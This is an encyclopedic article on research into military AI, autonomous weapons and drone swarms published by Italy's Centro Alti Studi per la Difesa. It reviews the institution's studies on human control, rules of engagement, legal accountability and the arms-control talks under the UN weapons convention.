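# Research on military AI, autonomy and emerging technologies at Italy's Centro Alti Studi per la Difesa

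## CASD, its research institutes and what they publish

The Centro Alti Studi per la Difesa (CASD), in English the Centre for High Defence Studies, is the Italian Ministry of Defence's school for senior officers and civilian managers, housed in Palazzo Salviati in Rome. The ministry, in *Centre for Defense Higher Studies (CASD)*, ranks it as the highest institution of its kind in the country. Its president, a three-star general or admiral, answers directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. CASD also publishes research on artificial intelligence (AI) in military decisions, autonomous weapons, drone swarms, cyber defence and other new technologies. Some of this work resembles university research and some a staff paper, and how reliable it is depends a good deal on who commissioned it and who checked it.

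### A staff college that became a university

CASD has four institutes, according to its page on the ministry's website, *Centre for High Defence Studies / School of Advanced Defence Studies*. The Istituto Alti Studi per la Difesa (IASD) takes colonels, brigadier generals and senior civil servants, along with some guests from industry, universities and the press. The Istituto Superiore di Stato Maggiore Interforze (ISSMI) is the joint staff college. Officers of the army, navy, air force and Carabinieri (Italy's military police force) spend an academic year there learning to plan joint operations, and officers from allied countries can join them. Ce.FLi is a logistics school. The Istituto di Ricerca e Analisi della Difesa (IRAD) is responsible for research.

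CASD's university status dates from 2020, when the budget committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved an amendment to the "relaunch decree", the government's pandemic economic aid package. The amendment turned CASD into a special-status university school for a three-year trial and let it offer doctorates in defence and security sciences, according to Difesa Online, an Italian defence news site. According to the summary of the terms in a later decree (Ministero della Difesa, 2021), CASD could take at most eight new doctoral candidates a year, and a committee of five, two chosen by the defence minister and three by the university minister, would produce a strategic plan. At the end of the trial, ANVUR, the national agency that evaluates universities, had to assess the results before the status could become permanent. CASD had already asked ANVUR to assess its research from 2015 to 2019, which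 no military body had done before, according to Difesa Online.

CASD gained permanent status on 4 July 2024 through a joint decree of the ministers for universities, defence and public administration. The decree appears in the Ministero della Difesa's *Procedura selettiva per il reclutamento di 1 ricercatore a tempo determinato* (2025), a recruitment notice that also gives funding and staffing figures. The 2020 law provides €908,007 a year from 2024 to cover eight fixed-term researchers, twice the number of professors. In March 2025 CASD's governing committees asked the ministry to advertise posts for two full professors and nine researchers. The faculty is small for a school that publishes on subjects ranging from the Arctic to satellite communications, which is probably one reason many of IRAD's authors come from outside.

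The Centro Militare di Studi Strategici (CeMiSS) long produced CASD's strategic studies. The minister revised its structure and working rules in a decree of 21 December 2012. A new decree of 11 November 2021 repealed those rules, on the ground that the ministry's needs had changed, and placed IRAD beside IASD and ISSMI as CASD's research institute. IRAD does more than run studies. It also houses the doctoral school, and its projects have to respect the national exercise that grades university research. In December 2023 IRAD was still directing applicants to a web address containing "CeMiSS". The older studies published under that name and the newer ones published under IRAD's belong to one line of work.

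### How a study comes about

IRAD's studies usually begin with the minister, who under Article 5 of the 2021 decree issues a directive every year on the research the institute is to carry out. The minister first consults the Chief of the Defence Staff and the Secretary General of Defence, each on subjects in their own field. Under that decree the Secretary General was also National Armaments Director, the ministry's head of procurement. The front matter of IRAD's *Applicazione di Artificial Intelligence per fini militari*, a 2023 staff college study of human control over autonomous weapons, describes much the same procedure and adds that the directive sets the themes.

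So authors mostly do not choose their own research questions, and the titles reflect this. The full Italian title of that 2023 study is nearly fifty words long and reads like a tasking order to identify certain criteria, define the consequences for the rules of engagement (the directives on when and how a force may use violence), and add some thoughts on the law.

The study also has a code, AS-SME-01, which may indicate that the army staff requested the work, since SME is the usual abbreviation of Stato Maggiore dell'Esercito. SMD and SMA would likewise stand for the defence staff and the air force staff. This is only a reasonable guess. The volume gives no key to the codes, and the 2023 research plan also had a theme coded AS-SSA-03, which matches none of the service staffs.

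In April 2023 IRAD opened public calls for people to write for that year's research plan and for its periodical, the *Osservatorio Strategico*. Both calls are listed in IRAD's *Bandi in evidenza/Calls in evidence*. Marsili was one successful applicant, according to *Winner of the selection by the Defense Research and Analysis Institute (IRAD)*. The theme was special forces in operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, with a request to also consider the "metaverse".

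For 2024, IRAD looked for authors within the ministry. IRAD's *Pubblicazione degli Avvisi di Ricognizione per il reperimento di risorse interne all'A.D* (2023) is a letter from its director, Colonel Gualtiero Iacono, to the minister's office, the defence staff and the headquarters of the army, navy, air force and Carabinieri. Iacono asked them to nominate, by 26 January 2024, qualified soldiers and civilians who would write without pay. A separate call that spring sought authors for "instant studies". IRAD can also draw on CASD's professors, contract researchers and doctoral students. ISSMI contributes studies that its students write in working groups during their course. Fourteen students, including officers from Somalia and Peru, wrote the 2023 study.

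The series contains work by authors as different as an army major on a staff course and a professor of international law, so the kind of study varies. But IRAD states in the 2023 study and in the *Osservatorio* that the analyses draw on open sources. Readers can therefore expect a synthesis of published doctrine, law and research, but not secret test results or the real performance of Italian weapons.

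### The publications and their disclaimer

*RICERCA*, CASD's list of its publications, has three series. The *Ricerche* series contains the commissioned studies, each on a single theme and often as long as a short book.

The *Osservatorio Strategico* publishes shorter analyses. It is older than IRAD, as 2025 was its twenty-seventh year, which puts its first in 1999. The fourth issue of 2025 (Ausiello, Balloni and colleagues, 2025) has eight articles by fifteen authors. Cinzia De Iesu's article on the ethics and law of military AI appears between one on low-orbit satellite networks and one on rivalry in the Arctic.

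The third series is an academic journal, the *Strategic Leadership Journal*, which CASD launched in 2023. In its first issue, the defence minister introduced it as a bridge between universities and the military.

Only the journal advertises peer review. According to the colophon of the Ministero della Difesa's *Strategic Leadership Journal*, all articles go through "double-blind" review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. However, the September 2024 issue (CASD, 2024) has a section called "Discussioni", which the editors mark as outside peer review; it includes a lieutenant colonel's article on cryptocurrencies and jihadist finance. The front matter of the *Osservatorio* and of the 2023 study names people responsible for revision and coordination but does not mention outside reviewers. IRAD has a scientific committee to supervise its publishing, which is a check,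 though a weaker one than anonymous review of each text.

All three series carry a disclaimer. The one in IRAD's volumes, called the *nota di salvaguardia*, states that the contents reflect only the authors' views, not those of the Ministry of Defence or of any military or civilian institution to which they belong. In the 2023 study, IRAD adds that its researchers are free to express their own views. The Ministero della Difesa's *Strategic Leadership Journal* (2025) has a similar notice, which also distinguishes the views in its articles from those of the journal's governing bodies.

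The disclaimer should be taken literally. If a group of staff college students recommends new rules of engagement for autonomous weapons, that is the students' opinion and should not be cited as Italian policy or as a sign that policy is about to change. But because the minister sets the themes on the advice of the top military and procurement officials, a commissioned study is decent evidence that somebody senior wanted an answer to the question, even if they later disagreed with the answer.

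The disclaimer does little to separate the authors from the institution. Many of them are serving officers. The journal's scientific committee included Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who was Chief of the Defence Staff in 2024, and its responsible editor, Admiral Giacinto Ottaviani, was National Armaments Director by 2025. An officer with a career ahead may well write with those readers in mind, though these ties do not prove that anyone has softened an argument.

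### The legal and technical terms

Most of the studies on AI rely on a few key terms. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree about the exact definition. A broad one includes some existing defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. If the term covers only machines that can understand a commander's wider intention, hardly any weapons qualify, and a ban would prohibit very little that armies own.

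International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Three of its principles come up again and again:

- Distinction: an attacker must tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
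- Precaution: the attacker must take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The 2023 study also lists necessity, which limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Distinction is partly a recognition problem, so better sensors may help. Proportionality looks harder to automate because it depends on judging the value of a particular target at a particular moment. With an autonomous weapon, a commander makes that judgement earlier and may not yet know exactly what the weapon will hit.

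Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which Italy is a party, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a method for the review or require the state to publish the result. Software complicates the review because a weapon that receives a new model afterwards may behave differently from the version the lawyers examined.

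The main diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states began the talks in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts that first met in 2017. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real moral, legal and operational control over the use of force. The 2023 study, written by officers, describes it as a principle that no treaty has codified and that not all states share.

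Emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) is a wider term that NATO and the Italian forces use for a group of fields they expect to change warfare. *Exploring the Benefits of a New Force Enabler* (Gilli, Gilli and Zaccagnini, 2022), a study for the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, reproduces the Italian defence staff's 2021 list: AI, quantum computing, robotics and autonomous systems, biotechnology and nanotechnology, smart materials, and hypersonic technology.

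### Italy's own effort in defence AI

In 2022 Gilli and colleagues called Italy a latecomer to defence AI that was trying to catch up. They identified probably the only programme devoted to AI alone, which had €190 million for 2021 to 2035, or under €13 million a year on average. Other AI work was part of larger projects such as a future combat aircraft. At the time, the armed forces wanted AI to support human decisions, with a person "in the loop" who chooses or approves each target. The defence staff also foresaw machines that act while a person supervises ("on the loop") and did not rule out machines that act without human involvement ("out of the loop") in the more distant future. The navy was the most reluctant to hand over control. By 2025 AI was a separate research priority for the ministry. The Ministero della Difesa's *Ricerca Tecnologica e Innovazione 2025* (2025), a volume from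 the National Armaments Directorate, lists AI "in all its forms", including systems of several cooperating agents, alongside autonomous systems in every domain, quantum technologies, and cyber tools for attack as well as defence. The money goes largely through the Piano Nazionale della Ricerca Militare, the national military research plan, to companies, universities and research centres. Projects in the volume include automatic target recognition with neural networks, a radar spread across a fleet of drones, and the concept design of a ship to carry drones. The Armaments Directorate pays for the hardware and software. CASD does not build these systems, but its authors write about what they would mean for commanders, budgets and the law.

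## The 2023 study on human control of autonomous weapons

In July 2023 a working group of the 25th ISSMI course, chaired by Andrea Cecchini, finished study AS-SME-01 for IRAD. The group had to determine when armed forces may stop approving every target and instead supervise a weapon that selects its own. It also had to say how this would affect the rules of engagement (ROE) and who should be held responsible if the weapon kills the wrong people.

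Broadly, the group argues that human supervision is already normal in missile defence and may suit attacks in simple environments, and that the commander who deploys the weapon should be held responsible. Some of these arguments are stronger than others.

### In, on and out of the loop

The group sorts weapons by what the operator does. With a human in the loop, the operator chooses the target and the weapon only helps hit it. The main example is guided munitions, whose sensors steer them towards a target that the person launching them already knows. The group also puts fire-and-forget missiles in this category, although some can search a set area for a target, destroy themselves if they find none, and take no instructions in the last phase of the attack.

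With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, works this way against incoming missiles, as does Iron Dome, the Israeli system that tracks rockets and calculates where to intercept them. According to the group, at least thirty countries have supervised defences of this kind, because waiting for approval would often mean firing too late. The group makes the same argument about any enemy whose AI runs at full speed.

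The group's example of an offensive weapon is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Harpy is an odd choice here because the group quotes a description of it searching for, identifying and attacking targets autonomously, and does not explain how an operator would call it off.

For out-of-the-loop weapons, the group cites a Dutch government definition under which no human can stop the attack after launch. It then suggests fitting these weapons with a remote kill switch, which would make them close to supervised weapons.

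### How much control is meaningful

Meaningful human control is meant as the standard for deciding which of these arrangements is acceptable. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom the group cites, extend the idea to the whole life of a weapon, including design and training. The United States considers "meaningful human control" too subjective and prefers "appropriate human judgment", though the group finds "appropriate" rather vague as well.

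IRAD's working group uses a five-level scale of human control. At level one, a person selects the target unaided, and at level two, a person chooses from options that the machine suggests. At level three, the person only accepts or rejects the machine's choice. At level four, the person supervises and can cancel the attack, and at level five, the person plans the mission and activates the weapon but has no further control.

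The group then proposes that forces stay at level one or two by default unless there is specific evidence that a weapon is safe to trust further. Going beyond that would need an exception that the international community of states has approved. The default is cautious because a weapon's behavior can be hard to predict. The weapon may learn, move for a long time over ground that has changed since the planning stage, coordinate with others in a swarm, suffer jamming or hacking, or react to other machines faster than anyone can follow.

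This rule is much stricter than "keep a human in the loop". Approving or rejecting a single target, which most people would call being in the loop, would need an exception, as would Phalanx and Iron Dome. But the group does not apply the rule in its chapter on rules of engagement, where supervision is the normal setting for defence, and it never reconciles the two.

### The risks and the six limits

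The group sees real advantages in autonomy. A machine does not fear for its life, so it may hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it can take over work such as bomb disposal. It sorts the risks under three headings, adapting a 2020 study by the American research organisation RAND:

| Kind of risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ethical and legal | The weapon breaks humanitarian law, and no one is clearly responsible |
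| Operational | Operators trust it too much or too little; enemies hack it, corrupt its data or fake its GPS signal; complex linked systems have more accidents |
| Strategic | Leaders resort to force more readily because fewer of their own soldiers are at risk; fighting escalates at machine speed; the technology spreads to small states, criminals and terrorists; nuclear deterrence weakens |

The nuclear risk is that if AI could locate all of a country's launchers, that country might fire first for fear of losing them.

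Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and accept its output without checking it. The group pairs it with automation complacency, a term from research on air accidents for operators who assume that the machine is handling a task and stop paying attention. Both are problems for on-the-loop control, which depends on a person staying alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

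To contain the risks, the group sets out six limits on use:

- Time: the weapon must finish its task within a period that fits the commander's intent, or else break off or ask for new instructions.
- Geography: it must stay inside set boundaries, particularly where military targets and civilian property lie close together.
- Task: commanders restrict what it may do, with tighter limits and harder tests if it can attack individual people and not just vehicles.
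- Reliability and predictability: designers set standards at the concept stage, and the forces keep checking them against data from use.
- Information: the operator must know what the system is meant to do and be able to find out, within a reasonable time, why it took a critical decision.
- Intervention: the operator must be able to stop or redirect it, and most quickly where it uses lethal force near civilians.

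These are sensible headings, but the group gives no figures for any of them. A commander would still have to decide how many minutes, how many square kilometres and what rate of error to allow.

### One aircraft in four roles

The group wants those decisions to be made in the rules of engagement (ROE). The rules could set the area, the duration, the permitted targets and the degree of autonomy, and programmers could then build them into the machine. The group also expects the AI to choose which rule applies in a given environment, which seems unwise because it gives the machine part of the decision that the rules are meant to constrain.

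The group organises the rules around four roles, each with its own logic, so that operators can understand why the system acts as it does. Its example is a drone avoiding another aircraft, but the scheme is clear enough to be applied to a hypothetical armed drone through a whole deployment.

The drone begins in the training role. The crew flies it in realistic conditions, but it cannot fire unless the operator authorises it. On real missions, an operator who becomes uneasy about a supervised drone can switch it to this role as a safeguard, so that it again needs approval to fire.

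While the drone is flying to its patrol area, another aircraft crosses its path. The emergency role, which stays active behind all the others, makes the drone swerve and then resume its mission. The role responds to damage and malfunctions in the same way. The group prefers supervision to approval here because the two aircraft might collide before an operator could understand what was happening.

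In the next stage of the scenario, the system comes under missile attack and switches to its defence role. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers five kilometres in five seconds, so the group rules out human approval as too slow and admits that even a human veto is hardly realistic. It instead calls for frequent automatic self-tests, with the results sent to the control station.

In the combat role, if the operator is in the loop, the drone finds a vehicle and waits for permission to attack, which takes time. If the operator is on the loop, the drone attacks unless told to stop. The group considers the second approach more effective but hard to apply in a city, and would choose between the two based on how complex the surroundings are.

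In either mode, a drone in the combat role has to check that the control link works in both directions. If the link fails, for example because the enemy jams it, the drone must hold or return to base. This is probably the most useful safety rule in the study, but the group applies it only to combat. The defence role can run independently at the same time, so a drone flying home without a link may still be defending itself with nobody able to stop it. That hardly matters if it releases decoys, but if it shoots at a launcher on the ground, the human operator is out of the loop for that shot. The group does not discuss this case.

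### Who answers for a mistake

The group considers it unacceptable to use a weapon without first defining a chain of responsibility, and it examines who could be held responsible. It assigns little responsibility to programmers, because the programmer of a system that learns can argue that no one could have predicted what it did. Manufacturers can make the same argument, and the group fears that making them liable would stop them from producing such weapons at all.

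The group discusses company liability at more length in its chapter on accountability. A company may be liable if it designs a weapon to break the law, makes one that the law forbids, or sells one in breach of an embargo. But no treaty forbids autonomous weapons as such, and many of their components also have civilian uses. If an army misuses a lawful weapon, the manufacturer is not liable unless it knew what the buyer intended. Victims who sue for compensation must prove that the company's conduct caused the harm, often in a foreign court and at their own expense.

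Joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, treats everyone in a common criminal plan as a principal offender. The doctrine does not work here because there is usually no such plan. At most, the people involved foresaw that harm might happen and accepted the risk (*dolus eventualis*), which the group says is not enough for a conviction before an international court.

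A machine could in theory have legal status and be held liable, but the law of war applies to people, and switching off or dismantling a robot deters nobody. Worse, operators could use the machine's liability to avoid their own. Tamburrini (2024), in *L’IA nell’azione bellica*, also rejects the idea that machines can be responsible for acts of war.

That leaves commanders, who choose the weapons, shape the ROE and have a duty to know what their forces can do. IRAD's group therefore sees them as the natural people to hold responsible. It cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who considers blaming a robot's commander as fair as blaming one who sends a pilot to bomb a "headquarters" that turns out to be a nursery school. The group also points out that the law of the sea recognises a ship as a warship only if an officer commands it, so a crewless autonomous vessel would not qualify.

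Human Rights Watch objects that it is unjust to prosecute commanders for machines they cannot adequately control. The study group replies that a commander's accountability is total, even if outsiders find it unfair. This is clear enough as a military ethic but weaker as criminal law. A commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it sometimes errs has only accepted a risk, so the objection that ruled out joint criminal enterprise applies here too. The usual doctrine about subordinates does not help much either, because it depends on whether the commander knew of their crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, and a drone commits no crime and cannot be punished. The argument is strongest against a commander who knew that the weapon was unfit for the place where it was used, and weakest when the harm was an honest accident.

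State responsibility fills part of this gap, because it does not depend in the same way on proving a guilty mind. If an operator controls the system directly, the operator's conduct counts as the state's. If an air defence system runs automatically, the relevant conduct is the decision to activate it. For systems in between, where the operator formally decides but has no time to judge, the group considers the conduct of the officials who adopted and deployed them.

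A state that breaks the law must stop, make reparation and give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. States' duties begin before any fighting, with the legal review of new weapons under Article 36, and the group says that a state should halt or redesign a system that cannot comply. These duties also cover arms exports and help for coalition partners. But the group does not want state responsibility to replace individual responsibility, partly because non-state armed groups may use these weapons too.

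### Where the argument strains

The group accepts on-the-loop defences partly because a person can intervene if they go wrong. Yet it calls this unrealistic in the defence role, and a footnote on automatic air defence says that the influence of an override becomes meaningless. These claims are compatible if the real control comes earlier. The crew of a Phalanx decides when and where to switch it on and against what kind of object, and can switch it off after one bad shot even if they could not have stopped that shot. The group partly acknowledges this when it adds that such weapons are widely accepted because they are stationary and defensive. But then human control comes mostly from the limits on time, place and task, and rather little from the veto. The same reasoning does not justify using a Harpy, which flies off to hunt for targets.

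In the chapter on roles, the group says that jamming may make supervised weapons unusable and so favour unsupervised ones. In its conclusions, however, it supports the European Parliament's call for an international ban on out-of-the-loop weapons, arguing that nobody can yet guarantee that they would respect humanitarian law. It adds that a former defence minister, Lorenzo Guerini, took a similar line, though in the words it quotes he asks only for clear and shared limits.

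The two statements are easiest to reconcile if the remark about jamming describes what armies will be tempted to do, and "hold or return to base" describes what they should do. The drawback of a ban is then that an enemy with a good jammer can send the drones home. Another solution would be to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person approved before the link failed, much as a guided missile does. The group does not choose between these two approaches.

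The Kargu-2 is harder to classify. The group states that no one has used a lethal weapon out of the loop, but also that Turkish forces used this drone in Libya in March 2020 to engage targets without an operator's authorisation. It gives no source for the episode. This was on-the-loop use if an operator was watching and could have stopped the drone, and the group does describe human control as "limited" rather than absent. The drone may also have had an autonomous mode that nobody switched on. Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues (2025), in *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione*, report that the Kargu-2 has autonomous aiming and facial recognition, but this does not establish what it did in Libya.

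Harpy is stronger evidence against the claim. IRAD's group had earlier classed it as a supervised weapon, but uses it as the example when explaining why level five gives the machine too much control. Level five is effectively out of the loop, though the group doesn't call it that. If Harpy belongs at that level, armies already own such weapons, and a ban would cover them.

### Tamburrini's account of human control

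The report by Battistelli and colleagues also gives only its authors' views. The disarmament institute Archivio Disarmo produced it with support from the Italian foreign ministry. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher at the University of Naples Federico II, wrote its chapter on human control.

Tamburrini bases part of his case on the weaknesses of current AI. A system with a low error rate in tests may still cause unlawful deaths, and engineers can predict its behaviour statistically but not in each case. He also argues from dignity, an objection that better technology would not answer. Someone whom a machine has selected to die cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is on the other side.

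Tamburrini uses a 2021 proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross as his framework. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and explain, and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objects, with limits on duration, area and scale, and with a human able to intervene in time. The proposal overlaps a good deal with the officers' six limits. The main difference is that the Red Cross wants to prohibit targeting people, while the officers ask for stricter limits and testing.

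In Tamburrini's view, Iron Dome seems to meet these conditions, since its operators mark out the area to protect and can disable it. He is more worried about aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force let an AI fly a fighter in a close-range dogfight, and the pilots on board never had to take over. The AI did not choose targets autonomously in the test, but Tamburrini considers that a feasible next step. A controller thousands of kilometres away would react too late, and the enemy could jam or shoot down one close by. The force would then have to abandon the mission or let the aircraft act autonomously, and he doubts that full autonomy would fit the Red Cross proposal. The officers left this choice open in their combat role.

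Tamburrini also disagrees with the officers about keeping a human in the loop. They say this guarantees full respect for meaningful human control, although they admit elsewhere that an operator's control can become superficial. Tamburrini distinguishes meaningful control from nominal control, in which a person signs off without really checking. His example is Israel's use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza, as reported by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Anonymous members of the targeting division said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that they worked as if in a factory, and that they felt judged on quantity. The same investigation reported errors in up to 10% of identifications, which at 100 targets a day could mean ten wrong targets a day if reviewers caught none.

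Tamburrini uses research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain the danger. People short of time tend to accept the option in front of them and neglect information they would have to look for. The evidence from Gaza comes from journalism based on anonymous sources, so it does not prove how the whole system worked, but it shows why a human in the loop also needs time, competence and permission to reject the machine's recommendation. The officers hope that their four roles will reduce automation bias by helping operators understand the machine. That may be right, but they also want the training role to increase trust in the machine, and if it performs well in training, operators may check it less in combat.

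### The CCW talks in late 2026

The officers' default rule relies on states agreeing on exceptions, and states are still far from doing so. The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, the UN treaty under which the talks are held, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Its 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Many had wanted to go further: midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

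Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the United States also worked to weaken the draft, as both had done with an expert report in September. By half past three on the last morning, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

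The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported. Drafting requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a binding text. In 2023 the officers suspected that the talks were stuck because governments feared a definition of meaningful human control strict enough to outlaw every autonomous weapon. The CCW still has no binding definition, so limits like the officers' six depend largely on what each government writes into its own ROE.

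## Articles on drone swarms and dual-use technologies

The officers' rules in the 2023 study were meant mainly for single weapons. They are harder to apply to a swarm, because one operator can hardly follow fifty drones at once, let alone veto each attack in time. Claudio Bertolotti, who writes on unconventional threats for the *Osservatorio Strategico*, discussed swarms there in *Le applicazioni militari dell'Intelligenza Artificiale e l'evoluzione della guerra* (2021). He expects them to favour attackers and make war more common.

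His evidence was already ageing, as all six items in the bibliography date from November 2018. Two are his own reports on the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, and four are talks from a workshop on swarming in Thun for Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. Most of the substance comes from the workshop, where Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency covered the technology, and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy covered strategy. He also cites a senior manager at Norinco, a Chinese state arms manufacturer, who predicted in Beijing that AI-supported intelligence will divide the world's armies into winners and losers. Since Norinco sells arms, the prediction is also a sales pitch.

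### Swarms and their technical limits

Bertolotti defines a swarm as a group of cheap autonomous machines, usually small drones or robots, that coordinate and carry out tasks without central command. He does not keep to this definition. He calls Iron Dome the first example of a defensive swarm, although its interceptors are not cheap and a central system directs them. He also cites the drones Islamic State used to kill Iraqi soldiers in the battle of Mosul, but people piloted those. The cases show that armed groups can now afford a small air force, but they provide little evidence about machines that coordinate.

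He is more careful about the technology. The drones in a swarm exchange data and usually navigate by satellite, and a technically superior enemy can block both. Engineers can make the drones more resistant to jamming, but that makes them more expensive, and the idea depends on the drones being cheap.

Machines were also weak at perception. They could process images and words but had no common sense and were easy to fool. They could attack only large, well-defined objects and could not tell civilian ones from military ones, so they could not lawfully choose their own targets near civilians.

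The third limit was the complexity of the task. Computers could not yet apply past experience to new situations, and smaller robots carry less computing power. Machines could already fly in formation, watch an area or inspect a simple building together. Researchers had repeatedly shown that people could control a swarm doing a single job, but there was no reliable way to control one through a changing mission. At critical moments a system might need more than one operator, which would cancel much of the reduction in personnel. Bertolotti therefore thought that military swarms would take time to appear and would probably start with surveillance away from combat.

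That forecast was too cautious. Israeli forces reportedly used a drone swarm over Gaza in May 2021, the same year as the article. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using small groups of drones, often three, with software that let them coordinate among themselves when each would strike. The remark about generalising is also out of date, because the AI models of 2026 handle unfamiliar tasks far better, although a small drone cannot carry the computers that the largest models need.

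Both cases fall short of the large, self-directing mass that Bertolotti had in mind. Most of the growth has been in drones that people fly one at a time. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Ukraine made fewer than 500 drones in 2022 and set a target of about 4.5 million for 2025, mostly "first-person view" models that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

### Attack, defence and stability

Bertolotti takes from Rickli a list of four ways to use force:

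- Denial: an army fights the enemy's forces and destroys them. The example is the Blitzkrieg, which Bertolotti places in the First World War, though it belongs to the Second.
- Punishment: it hits civilians and infrastructure to put indirect pressure on the enemy, as American bombers did in the Second World War.
- Risk: it threatens escalation, as both sides did in the Cold War.
- Decapitation: it kills the enemy's leaders, as the United States did with drones under George W. Bush and Barack Obama.

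Swarms are mainly a means of denial, because they could concentrate mass, firepower and speed in one place at low cost. Peace is stable when nobody gains by attacking. Nuclear weapons currently give defenders the advantage, while attackers already have it in cyberspace. If swarms become a normal part of strategy, attackers will probably gain the advantage in physical war too, and conflict will become the norm.

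The last step of Bertolotti's argument is the weak one. His main reason for it is that no effective defence against swarms exists, but defenders can build swarms too, and he says that researchers are working on contests between them. He also does not explain how swarms would undo the effect of nuclear weapons. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear missiles deters an invasion by drones much as it deters one by tanks.

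The same periodical, the Osservatorio Strategico, later carried Marone's (2022) summary of an opposing study by Calcara and colleagues, who deny that drones have revolutionised war. They argue that using drones well takes trained people and a large military organisation, so drones do little to help the weaker side. Drones also remain vulnerable to air defences, and ground troops can still hide from them, especially in cities. The study concerns drones in general, however, and a swarm might overwhelm air defences that would stop a few aircraft.

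The war in Ukraine has tested both views on a huge scale. In the opening article of the *Osservatorio*'s fourth issue of 2025, Ausiello and Poli say that drones have changed how armies operate there, but they also describe trenches, static front lines and artillery duels that recall the world wars. If cheap drones strongly favoured the attacker, the front lines would probably move more. The evidence is imperfect, because few of these drones fly in swarms and the stalemate has other causes, including air defences that keep both air forces cautious.

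Long-range attacks on cities and bases may be different. Centro Machiavelli's *Dalla superiorità alla saturazione* (2026) argues that the common comparison between the price of a cheap drone and that of the missile that shoots it down is misleading if one ignores what the drone would have hit. It can be rational to spend far more than the drone's price to save a power station. Defence becomes harder to sustain when the attacker repeatedly sends cheap drones in large numbers. So Bertolotti was probably right that masses of cheap weapons would strain defences, but wrong to treat this as a general advantage for attack, because an army that exhausts a city's interceptors may still be unable to advance on the ground.

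### The claim that ethics loses wars

Bertolotti's most striking claim is that whoever ignores ethics and uses AI to the full "sarà sempre avvantaggiato" (will always have the advantage) on the battlefield. He repeats the point in his conclusions, writing that only those who neglect ethics will prevail. His only support is a footnote citing one of his own earlier articles.

The argument has some merit, because human approval takes time and depends on a link that the enemy can jam, and a few seconds could matter a good deal in a fight between two swarms.

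But "always" is much too strong, and the rest of the article gives reasons to doubt it. If machines are easy to fool and cannot recognise civilian objects, an army that uses them without restrictions will waste ammunition on decoys and may hit its own side. A sensible commander would want much of the testing that lawyers demand, even if they did not demand it. Bertolotti also says that AI stops being decisive when both sides have comparable forces, and that the Taliban changed their tactics in response to drones, which suggests that the advantage lasts only until opponents match it or adapt.

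Breaking the rules also has consequences away from the battlefield. Ausiello and Poli report that repeated accounts of war crimes in Ukraine were one reason NATO countries widened their military aid from mid-2023, adding modern tanks, rocket launchers and Patriot air defence batteries. This was a serious setback for the side accused of the crimes, even if AI had little to do with it.

It would be more defensible to claim only that some restraints slow some missions or cause them to miss targets. The difference matters for policy because Bertolotti wants states to agree on legal tools and on ethics that are as widely shared as possible, and no government would have much reason to sign such an agreement if the unscrupulous always won.

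### Marsili and the dual-use problem

Agreeing on rules is even harder when the same drone can inspect crops or find a target for artillery. Marco Marsili examines this problem in *Emerging and disruptive technologies*, an article in the first 2025 issue of the Ministero della Difesa's *Strategic Leadership Journal*. Marsili is a researcher at Ca' Foscari University of Venice and one of the authors IRAD selected in 2023.

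A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Synthetic biology can produce vaccines or weapons, and a quantum computer that helps chemists might also break the encryption that protects banks. In Marsili's account, traditional arms control depends on telling military goods from civilian ones, which no longer works well. Private companies, which develop much of the technology, put profit before international norms. Governments that see innovation as a contest with rivals are reluctant to share what they know. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the technology changes in the meantime.

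He describes these technologies as neutral in design and says their character depends on their use. This is fair for a camera drone but less convincing for lethal autonomous weapons, which take up much of the article and have no civilian use. Many of their components do have civilian uses, but a rule against the finished weapon need not restrict them.

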